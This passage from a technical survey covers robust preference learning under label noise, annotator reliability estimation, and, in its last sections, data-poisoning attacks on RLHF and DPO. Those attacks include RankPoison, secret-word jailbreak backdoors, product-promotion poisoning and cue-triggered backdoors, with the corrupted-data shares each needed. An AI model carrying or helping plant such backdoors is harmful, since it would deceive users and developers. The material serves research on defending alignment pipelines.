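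Distributionally robust optimization usually prepares a model for the worst case. Among all reweightings of the data that stay close to the original, it finds the one with the highest average loss and trains against that. Applied directly to preference labels, this could backfire by emphasising wrong labels, which tend to have large losses. Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues derived from this framework, uses a loss that has the opposite effect:

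$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau \log\Big(\frac1n \sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss for pair $i$, and the pair's weight in training is proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, if one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another has a loss of 3, the first gets 95% of their combined weight and the second gets 5%. As $\tau$ grows, the weights even out and the training loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

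*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested reweighting on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters after flipping preference labels at random. The model's win rate against a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels was 51% when 5% of labels were flipped and 34% when 30% were flipped. The test didn't include ordinary DPO on the flipped labels, so it can't show how much the reweighting helped.

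### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* uses the earlier loss that mixes flips into the prediction, but replaces the constant flip rate with an estimate for each pair. A logistic regression computes this estimate from the two answers' lengths, probabilities under the policy, and DPO rewards, using the average and absolute difference of each. After a warm-up in which the policy learns enough to help fit the regression, training alternates between updating the regression and the policy. If a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the policy learns the opposite of the labelled preference.

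The warm-up matters because a reversed reward with high flip rates can also fit the labels. In one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85% to 99% when training alternated every 20 batches. The paper also proves that the method finds the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the regression finds the right flip rates if the preferences are accurate, but neither condition holds at the start of training.

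The researchers trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. Unlike most tests in this field, theirs made flips depend on the content: a logistic model scored each pair, and the program flipped those that scored above a threshold. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that each trained model ranked correctly:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
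| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Flip rate estimated per pair | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

Robust DPO helped at low flip rates but did worse than guessing when 40% of labels were flipped, probably because its assumption of a uniform rate no longer held. Using estimated rates almost eliminated the damage from flipped labels, though it had a smaller effect on the policy's own answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the policy trained with estimated rates had a 69.8% win rate against the model before DPO, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO. The gain was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose win rate rose from 56.1% with ordinary DPO to 68.5% with estimated rates.

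This test suits the method unusually well because the researchers generated the errors with a logistic model of the pair's features, and the method estimates them with the same kind of model. The match wasn't perfect, since they limited the estimator to length features. Real bias can also take a form that the method can't represent. For example, a rater who favours long answers makes mistakes only when choosing the longer one. But the regression uses the average length and the absolute difference in length, so it gives a pair the same flip rate whichever answer the rater chose.

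### A third possibility: no clear preference

A label can also be uninformative without being wrong, as when an annotator has to choose between two equally good answers. PLC-DPO, the method that Cho, Ahn and Yun propose, therefore divides each label's weight among three possibilities: "clean", "flip" and "tie". It starts from the margin $m$, which is DPO's reward gap in favour of the labelled answer, and subtracts a running average of recent margins. Dividing by their standard deviation gives $z$. Three scores follow:

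$$s_{\text{clean}} = \log w_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flip}} = \log w_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = \log w_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

The $w$ terms are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the scores change with $z$. The shares are the exponentiated scores divided by their sum. The clean share multiplies the ordinary loss, the flip share multiplies the loss for the reversed label, and the tie share multiplies $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which pushes the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and later applies the correction more strongly when one share dominates.

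Because $z$ is relative to the average, PLC-DPO can reverse a label that the policy agrees with. Suppose the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.5. The policy gives the answer labelled as better a 62% chance of being better. But $z$ is −1.5, so with equal starting weights and both $\tau$ values at 1, the flip share is 91%. The experiments also suggest that the method overestimates flips. The flip shares averaged 26.5% when the researchers flipped 5% of labels, and 47% when they flipped 30%. However, UltraFeedback probably already contained some errors, and Cho and colleagues caution that the shares aren't calibrated probabilities.

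Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, as judged by a reward model. The next-best method reached 55.5%. With 30% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, while Dr. DPO won 34% in the same test. That test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. PLC-DPO was still ahead when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged two of the benchmarks, but on one of them it led ROPO, a rival method, by only 56.75% to 56.5%.

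Most of PLC-DPO's gain came from reversing labels and from delaying the correction. On four benchmarks, removing the flip option lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, and removing the warm-up and the confidence rule lowered it to 48.9%. Removing the tie option lowered it by only 1.4 points. Ties mattered more when the data contained many of them. With 30% of the pairs replaced by pairs of equal score, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data. On a separate dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie share rose as expected, but only slightly, from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most people had called a tie.

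### Comparing labels with those of similar answers

SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar answers. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and matching label $i$ with the prediction for answer $j$ costs

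$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

The $z$ terms are numerical descriptions of the answers, produced by a pretrained language model, so the cost is low when the answers are similar and the prediction $\hat r_j$ agrees with the label $r_i$. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the labels, leaving out those with the highest cost, and trains the reward model on the matched ones. If ten nearly identical answers are labeled "good" and an eleventh is labeled "bad", the eleventh will probably remain unmatched.

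The researchers set $\kappa$ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise, so a bad estimate would make them discard too many labels or too few. They tested the method on the three datasets Cleanlab had rated fairly clean, after converting the scores to "good" or "bad" and flipping 20% of these labels. The method raised the share of variation in the test labels that the reward model explained from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer, from 40% to 46% on UltraFeedback and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the other methods reached 28%, 46% and 75%. Leaving out labels produced most of the gain, since a version that ignored the similarity between answers still reached 28%, 45% and 75%.

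The better reward model also made policies slightly safer. After reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one benchmark and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

The paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere, but it describes its own simulated errors using fixed flip rates for "good" and "bad" labels. Errors that depend on content would be a harder test. If annotators had wrongly marked all eleven similar answers "bad", SelectiveRM would match these labels as easily as correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that noise that imitates a consistent pattern could defeat the method.

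## Estimating how reliable each teacher is

Most of the methods described so far judge labels without considering who gave them. A dataset usually mixes labels from careful and careless teachers, and a program that can tell the teachers apart can give more weight to the careful ones' labels. This requires a record of which teacher gave each label, and usually several teachers to label each pair. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, point out that public preference datasets typically lack this combination, partly because of the cost.

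### Majority votes

The simplest way to use repeated labels is to take a vote. Suppose three teachers each get 20% of pairs wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and with five such teachers it falls to 5.8%.

Shared mistakes remove much of this gain. Suppose each of the three teachers still errs on 20% of pairs, but half of those mistakes fall on the same pairs, perhaps because the camera angle hides the robot's foot. The majority is then wrong 13% of the time, and adding more teachers with the same view cannot bring this below 10%. If the teachers share all their mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single teacher.

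A majority vote gives a careless teacher the same weight as a careful one. If one teacher errs 10% of the time and two others err 40% of the time, all independently, the majority is wrong on 20.8% of pairs, about twice as often as the careful teacher alone.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If the program knew each teacher's error rate $e$, it could weight that teacher's vote by $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. The careful teacher would get a weight of 2.20 and the other two 0.41 each, so the careful one would outvote them. But the program knows neither the error rates nor the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates both together. For preference labels it works roughly like this:

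1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each teacher's error rate from how often they depart from the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, using the estimated error rates to weight the votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates settle.

Suppose the careful teacher picks $A$ and the other two pick $B$. The careful teacher's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for $A$, and each of the other votes gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for $B$. The combined odds are $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$ to 1 for $A$, so the probability that $A$ is right is 80%.

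The method can work without an answer key because careful teachers agree with other people more often. In this example, the careful teacher agrees with each careless one on 58% of pairs, while the two careless ones agree with each other on only 52%. Write $m_i = 1 - 2e_i$ for the share of pairs that teacher $i$ gets right minus the share they get wrong. If errors are independent, the share of pairs on which two teachers agree minus the share on which they disagree is $a_{ij} = m_i m_j$. The careful teacher's reliability follows from the three agreement rates:

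$$m_1^2 = \frac{a_{12}\,a_{13}}{a_{23}} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So $m_1$ is 0.8, which means an error rate of 10%. But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and would mean an error rate of 90%. Agreement rates are the same whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, much as reversing both the reward and the planner changed nothing in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, so the method has to assume that teachers are right more often than wrong. It also overrates teachers who share a bias, because they agree with each other.

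### Crowds that train a robot

Crowd-PrefRL brings this idea to reinforcement learning, using a different algorithm called the Spectral Meta-Learner. Every teacher labels every pair, with $f_i = +1$ for segment $A$ and $-1$ for segment $B$. The program calculates how strongly each two teachers' labels vary together, arranges the results in a covariance matrix, and takes its leading eigenvector $v$. This gives one weight per teacher, and the combined label is

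$$\hat y = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)$$

If the teachers' errors are independent, the covariance between two teachers is proportional to $m_i m_j$, so reliable teachers tend to get larger weights. The calculation takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

Chhan's team simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers by drawing B-Pref's rationality, discount and mistake settings at random. Most of these teachers had error rates between 15% and 40%. On Walker, the weighted labels were more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of 300 crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when the teachers' error rates differed more. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best single teacher.

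The researchers then trained policies with two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd in which weighting made labels about four points more accurate. With that crowd, weighting led to higher returns than majority voting on all three tasks and came close to a perfect teacher on Walker and Quadruped. With the other crowd, the two methods were about equally accurate and weighting had minimal benefit. The method needs 15 labels for each pair, and the experiments don't show whether labeling 15 times as many pairs once each would have worked better.

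In another test, the teachers had different goals for a one-legged robot that could run forwards or jump high. Of the 15 simulated teachers, 11 judged it only by speed and the other four only by height. After the teachers labelled 100 pairs of clips from early in training, the majority's weights were mostly above zero and the minority's mostly below. Later in training, the robot had learned to do both, so clips that were better by one standard were usually better by the other. The two groups then gave much the same labels, so the weights no longer separated them.

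Chhan and colleagues used 150 teachers, split into groups of 110 and 40, and a clustering algorithm found the two groups from the early weights alone. When they combined the labels within each group, about 1% of the minority's combined labels and none of the majority's were wrong by each group's own standard. They didn't train a policy for the minority.

If the program uses the weights to produce one label for everyone, the formula reverses the vote of any teacher whose weight is negative. This recovers what a teacher meant if they misread the instructions and pressed the wrong keys. But if a minority teacher actually wanted the robot to jump higher, their vote for a higher jump counts against it.

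### Policy shaping and reliably wrong teachers

Policy shaping offers a simple formula for using a teacher's praise and blame when their reliability is known. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each reaction as a "right" or "wrong" label on an action. The teacher's consistency $C$ is the probability that a label matches the best policy, so $1-C$ plays the part of the flip rate. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

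$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and two net approvals, this gives $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 94\%$. Only the difference matters, so seven approvals and five disapprovals give the same 94%. At $C = 0.55$, reaching 94% takes 14 net approvals.

A teacher with $C = 0.2$ is wrong four times out of five, but two net *disapprovals* from this teacher also give 94%. If the program knows $C$, these labels are as informative as a reliable teacher's, as with the always-wrong teacher that Hosseini and colleagues describe.

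The agent also learns from the task's own reward, and policy shaping multiplies each action's probability of being best based on that reward by its probability based on feedback. Suppose exactly one of two actions is best. If the first has a 30% chance of being best based on reward and a 94% chance based on feedback, its combined probability is 87% after rescaling so that the two actions' probabilities add up to one.

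Griffith's team tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scaled the results so that 0 equals the performance of an agent learning from the game's score alone. When the teacher gave feedback on every action with a consistency of only 0.55, policy shaping scored 0.21 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.14 and 0.03. Policy shaping had an advantage in this comparison because it received the true $C$, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a 2015 study validated the approach with human trainers.

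If the program assumes $C = 0.8$ for a teacher whose real consistency is 0.2, it becomes more confident in the wrong actions with every label. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulated eight trainers in Pac-Man with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9. Estimating each trainer's consistency clearly beat assuming 0.8 for all of them, and also beat learning without feedback.

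Even a correct $C$ simplifies how human teachers give feedback. When the trainers of MacGlashan's "bad" dogs praised a detour, policy shaping would have counted the praise as evidence that the detour was the best action.

### Checking feedback against the agent's own experience

An agent that also receives a trustworthy reward can use it to check the teacher. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) presents REPaIR, a method that does this separately for each action in each situation. The program records the total reward of each episode when it ends. It then takes the best total from any episode that contained the action and rescales it so that the lowest value on record is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the program's trust in praise for that action, and one minus the result is its trust in criticism.

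When combined with policy shaping, REPaIR keeps feedback with a trust of at least 0.35, reverses it at 0.05 or below, and ignores anything in between. Suppose the recorded totals run from −40 to 90. If the teacher praises an action whose best episode scored 60, the trust is $100/130 \approx 0.77$ and REPaIR keeps the praise. If the action's best episode scored −35, the trust is 0.04 and REPaIR turns the praise into criticism.

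When a teacher rightly objects to a wasted step in an otherwise excellent episode, the rule makes the program reverse the objection, because the step gets the episode's high total.

In a simulated sorting task, Kessler Faulkner's team varied the share of situations in which the feedback was correct from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. They compared REPaIR with fixed levels of trust that didn't match the teacher's real accuracy. Combined with policy shaping, REPaIR did at least as well as more than half of these fixed levels at all six levels of accuracy. Combined with either of two versions of TAMER, it did so at five of the six.

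Estimating trust separately for each situation suits teachers who are unreliable only about some things, such as a person who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) observe that most methods that allow for inaccurate advice trust a person equally in every situation, and they propose a method that varies the trust. The REPaIR method depends on a correct reward function, which most tasks that rely on human feedback lack.

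### Choosing whom to ask

Reliability estimates can also guide who gets the next question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave PEBBLE four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different range of behaviour. They let B-Pref's rationality constant depend on the pair:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(A,B)\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big)$$

The more teacher $i$ knows about the two segments, the larger $\beta_i(A,B)$ is. On Walker, picking a teacher at random for each question gave an average final return of 259, and picking the most expert one gave 890. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756. Each average is over five runs, and results varied widely between runs, especially on the pole-balancing task.

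Some pairs combine two kinds of behaviour, and no single teacher understands both. Choosing pairs of similar segments avoids such pairs, and raised the Walker return to 950. But it lowered the return on the pole task to 580, perhaps because comparing similar segments often gives the reward model little information. Balancing similarity against the reward models' disagreement gave returns of 939 on Walker and 794 on the pole task.

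The program in these experiments was given the correct expert for each pair, so the results show how much a good estimate of expertise could help, but not how to get one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a similar adjustment for language models. It changes the Bradley-Terry model to reflect how closely an annotator's feedback can be expected to match their true preferences, given what they know. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

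Such an adjustment probably works better when uninformed annotators err at random than when they err in one direction. If they prefer the more confident of two answers 60% of the time, the ordinary model fits a reward gap of 0.41. Setting $\beta = 0.2$ treats the weak preference as a result of poor judgement and raises the estimated true gap to $0.41/0.2 \approx 2$. If no better-informed annotator labels such pairs, the correction makes the bias five times as large.

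The most accurate teacher isn't always the most informative. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. A professor who never errs reveals only the order, but a noisier professor errs more often when the difference in relevance is smaller, so the frequency of mistakes also shows how large the difference is.

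This works only with a moderate amount of noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer gives $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ of information about the gap in value between two options, where $p$ is the chance of a correct choice. For a fixed gap, the information is greatest at the $\beta$ that makes the teacher right about 92% of the time. The noisy professor in the paper's example has $\beta = 0.01$, so the chance of preferring a paper type worth 8 to one worth 5 is below 51%. Measuring that gap with a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 answers.

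Freedman's team wrote an algorithm that decides at each step whether to recommend a conference or ask a question, and which professor to ask. It plans several steps ahead and weighs what it might learn from an answer against the cost of asking. A version that chose when to ask but was assigned a professor at random typically failed to find the best conference. The full algorithm also learned the relevance scores more accurately than programs that asked questions for a fixed period, but those programs used the professor with $\beta = 0.01$, so the choice of teacher probably explains part of the difference.

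The paper also shows how to compare teachers' reliability by asking them the same question repeatedly. If one teacher picks the better option 90% of the time and another 70%, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so the first teacher's $\beta$ is about 2.6 times as large. This method requires someone to already know which option is better. It also requires each teacher's repeated answers to be independent, which is unlikely if teachers remember what they said.

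Language-model developers can choose the questions and the teachers together. In experiments reported in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), this produced more accurate reward estimates than choosing only the questions or only the teachers.

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead the program to rarely ask some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on whom the program asks. Their model assumes all teachers want the same thing, so any difference in values would look like a lack of rationality.

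### Error or disagreement

Annotators' preferences can differ because they make different mistakes or because they hold different values. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, tested their method only on different mistakes. They simulated 100 annotators per task with different levels of randomness, short-sightedness and carelessness, all judging by the same true reward.

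One method combines several reward models without trying to identify good annotators. Each model turns a state and action into a probability distribution over a hidden code, then computes the reward from a sample of that code. A heavy penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed bell curve, which narrows the range of rewards and limits the influence of contradictory labels. The method gives more weight to models whose distributions are further from the bell curve, on the reasoning that a model with no information about an input stays close to it. If two models have KL divergences of 1 and 3 from the bell curve, they get weights of 12% and 88%.

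With these annotators, PEBBLE's return on Walker fell to about half its level with a perfect teacher, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss. Its advantage over PEBBLE was large with 100 annotators and smaller with ten. Xue and colleagues describe their work as separate from research on people with different intentions.

A single reward model hides differences in people's values. If 70% of people always prefer detailed answers and 30% always prefer brief ones, the labels look the same as those from a population in which everyone picks the detailed answer 70% of the time. Asking each person several times would distinguish these two cases, but not a value from a bias, since both can produce consistent answers.

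A developer can test teachers on a trusted reference set, a set of comparisons whose right answers it has established independently, for instance by checking the facts in two answers. This shows whether a teacher is mostly right or mostly wrong, which agreement rates alone can't, and it can expose a bias that the whole crowd shares. But a small set gives only a rough estimate. If a teacher gets 10 of 50 reference questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is about 11% to 33%. The estimate also applies only to similar questions, so a teacher who is good at spotting arithmetic mistakes may still be a poor judge of medical advice.

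No reference set can show whose values are correct. If the developer records "detailed" as the right answer, the 30% who prefer brevity will score badly and lose influence, however carefully they work. Even filtering by consistency can have this effect, as the PluriHarms ratings suggested. Rewarding agreement also gives annotators a reason to guess the expected answer rather than give their own, a problem covered in the section on defences. It is safer to weight teachers by their accuracy on checkable questions and to treat stable disagreement on other questions as a possible difference in values.

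The developer then has to decide how to combine the groups' preferences, which Freedman and colleagues call an open problem in social choice theory. Chhan and colleagues review some later methods that learn a range of possible rewards across users and others that maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied person or group. In the example, a policy trained strongly on the average preference would give nearly everyone detailed answers. If each group cares only about its preferred length and the policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, protecting the least satisfied group would mean writing half the answers in each style, even if only 1% of people wanted brevity.

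## What adversarial annotators can do to a trained model

Test questions with known answers can expose a careless annotator, but a dishonest one can answer them correctly and lie on the rest. The damage depends on what the attacker controls, what they know about the rest of the data, and what they want the model to do.

### Attackers and their aims

| Attacker | Can change | Usually knows |
|---|---|---|
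| Hired annotator | Labels on their own pairs, and sometimes the prompts | The instructions and their own share of the data |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Prompts, answers and labels | Whatever is public |
| Ordinary chatbot user | Their own prompts and ratings | Their own conversations |
| Someone inside the training platform | Any label, prompt or answer | The whole dataset, and perhaps the models |

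Some attackers might want to damage the model in general, for example by making it less helpful. Others might want it to promote a product or a political view. An attacker may also want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. General damage is the easiest to notice because ordinary tests measure it, while a backdoor can leave those test results unchanged.

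### Longer answers from reversed labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. Their method, RankPoison, selects labels whose reversal should make the model's answers longer without making them noticeably less safe. Many companies charge for language models by text length, so longer answers cost users more.

The researchers reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, and used it to train a reward model and then a policy based on LLaMA-7B. For comparison, they also reversed a random 5% from among the pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer:

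| Labels | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed by RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

The reward model changed only moderately, from preferring the longer of two answers on 42% of test pairs to preferring it on 50%. After policy training, answers were 36% longer, which fits the earlier point that training a policy can amplify a small bias in the reward.

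RankPoison had limits. With 1% of labels reversed, it was no better than reversing labels chosen at random. A backdoor version was meant to lengthen answers only to prompts with a certain cue. It lengthened answers to 70% of those prompts, but also to 54% of prompts without the cue. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the cue rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, and a developer might well notice either change.

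Filtering out the 5% of labels with the highest training loss helped only partly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed some correct safety labels along with the false ones.

### A backdoor that fools the reward model first

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who controls some prompts and their labels but not the answers. The attacker wants a secret word that makes the model comply with any harmful request, while the model stays safe for people who don't use the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by corrupting some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

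Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to mislead the smaller reward model. On prompts with the secret word, the share of pairs in which it scored the harmless answer higher fell from 73% to 43%. Making the policy misbehave took about ten times as much corrupted data:

| Corrupted share | Reward model correct, ordinary prompts | Reward model correct, prompts with the secret word | Backdoor in the policy |
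|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, stronger |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same throughout, so a routine test of the reward model would not have revealed the attack. The larger model was about equally vulnerable at both stages.

The policy is harder to corrupt partly because the attacker can't write or label the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The policy has to produce a harmful answer on its own before the reward model can reward it. Suppose it does this on 1% of the prompts that contain the secret word, and training draws one answer per prompt. One pass over the prompts then rewards about 21 harmful answers if 5% of the data is corrupted, and about two if 0.5% is.

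Training the policy for longer gives it more chances to learn the backdoor. When Rando and Tramèr trained it for two passes instead of one, corrupting 3% of the data was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5%. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but had little effect on other harmful topics. Corrupting the most harmful conversations affected the reward model little more than corrupting randomly chosen ones.

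These results depend on the developer using the same prompts for the reward model and the policy. If the policy trained only on other prompts, it would never see the secret word or earn a reward for responding to it. The researchers also assumed that nobody checked the labels. Even so, they said a 5% share might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Promoting products and opinions

An attacker who can also write the answers can put a message directly into the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added 2,000 to the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes (1% of its original size). The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model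 was a 3-billion-parameter version.

With HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on clean data scored an answer that praised the subject higher than the original good answer in 31% of pairs. The attack raised this to 95%, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%. With SHP, even the clean reward model scored the praising answers higher in 62% of pairs, perhaps because a capable language model had written them. The attack raised this to 91%.

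In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. An attack counted as successful if the intended message became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment. Praise was easier to teach than criticism. For all six subjects on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP, at least 95% of answers contained praise, whereas in five of the attempts to teach criticism, the message appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

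The strongest attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer will attract complaints, even if it scores well on a standard test. An advertiser would want the message to appear only where it seemed natural. Baumgärtner and colleagues left this kind of selective attack to future work.

Their attack also corrupted the examples that the policy learned to imitate before any reward training. A clean reward model choosing among the corrupted policy's early answers selected few that contained the message, but it did select such answers once most of those available contained it. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the imitation examples.

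### Twenty-one models, very different results

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. They corrupted 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset so that a cue in the prompt would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. On average across the four subjects, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the cue, nearly all models mentioned the subjects about as often as clean models did.

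Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase in mentions was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 78 points at 14 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 points at 13 billion. The increase also varied by subject. After the attack, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often, but Tesla only 6 points more.

A second set of attacks corrupted 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse in one quality when the cue was present. As scored by a separate reward model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model attacked, and instruction-following by 15 to 47. Truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20 points and honesty by 0.2 to 12. It may be harder to train models to be untruthful, but the reward model may also be worse at detecting falsehoods than unhelpfulness.

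Robust DPO gave almost no protection. It corrects for labels flipped at random, but these false labels were all on prompts with the cue. With Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness was 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, lowered the damage to 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts changed more.

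Searching for the exact cue wouldn't remove all the risk. Rewording the cue reduced the attack's effect on Llama-3-8B's helpfulness from 48 points to between 2 and 19, but didn't always disable the attack. In another test, the cue was a date, and the models also misbehaved when given later dates that had not appeared in training.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model, but the formula they fit to their results doesn't support this. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, it is

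$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the corrupted share. Each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. But corrupting 0.1% of the data raises it by only 15%, from roughly 6 mentions in 10,000 answers to 7.

### Whether DPO needs fewer false labels

DPO has no separate reinforcement-learning stage in which a backdoor could fail to reach the policy. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters, using three models with about 7 billion parameters and the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr. They planted a backdoor by corrupting either random comparisons or those they estimated would most influence training.

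The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to prompts with the cue from 1 to 5. The researchers also used a clean reward model to measure how much worse these answers were than answers to the same prompts without the cue:

| Corrupted share | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, chosen | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, chosen |
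|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

A well-chosen 0.5% of comparisons did as much harm as a random 4% when rated by GPT-4, and somewhat less when measured by the reward gap. The result also varied between models. With Mistral 7B, 0.5% produced a reward gap of only 1.62, and it took 1% to reach 4.57.

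The paper contrasts its 0.5% with the 4–5% needed to corrupt a policy through reinforcement learning, but the lower figure is for labels chosen by the attacker and the higher one is for labels picked at random. With random labels, DPO also needed about 4%, so removing the reinforcement-learning stage didn't by itself make the attack much easier. DPO seems to be more vulnerable because an attacker can work out which comparisons matter most. Rando and Tramèr had gained little from choosing comparisons, although they used a different criterion.

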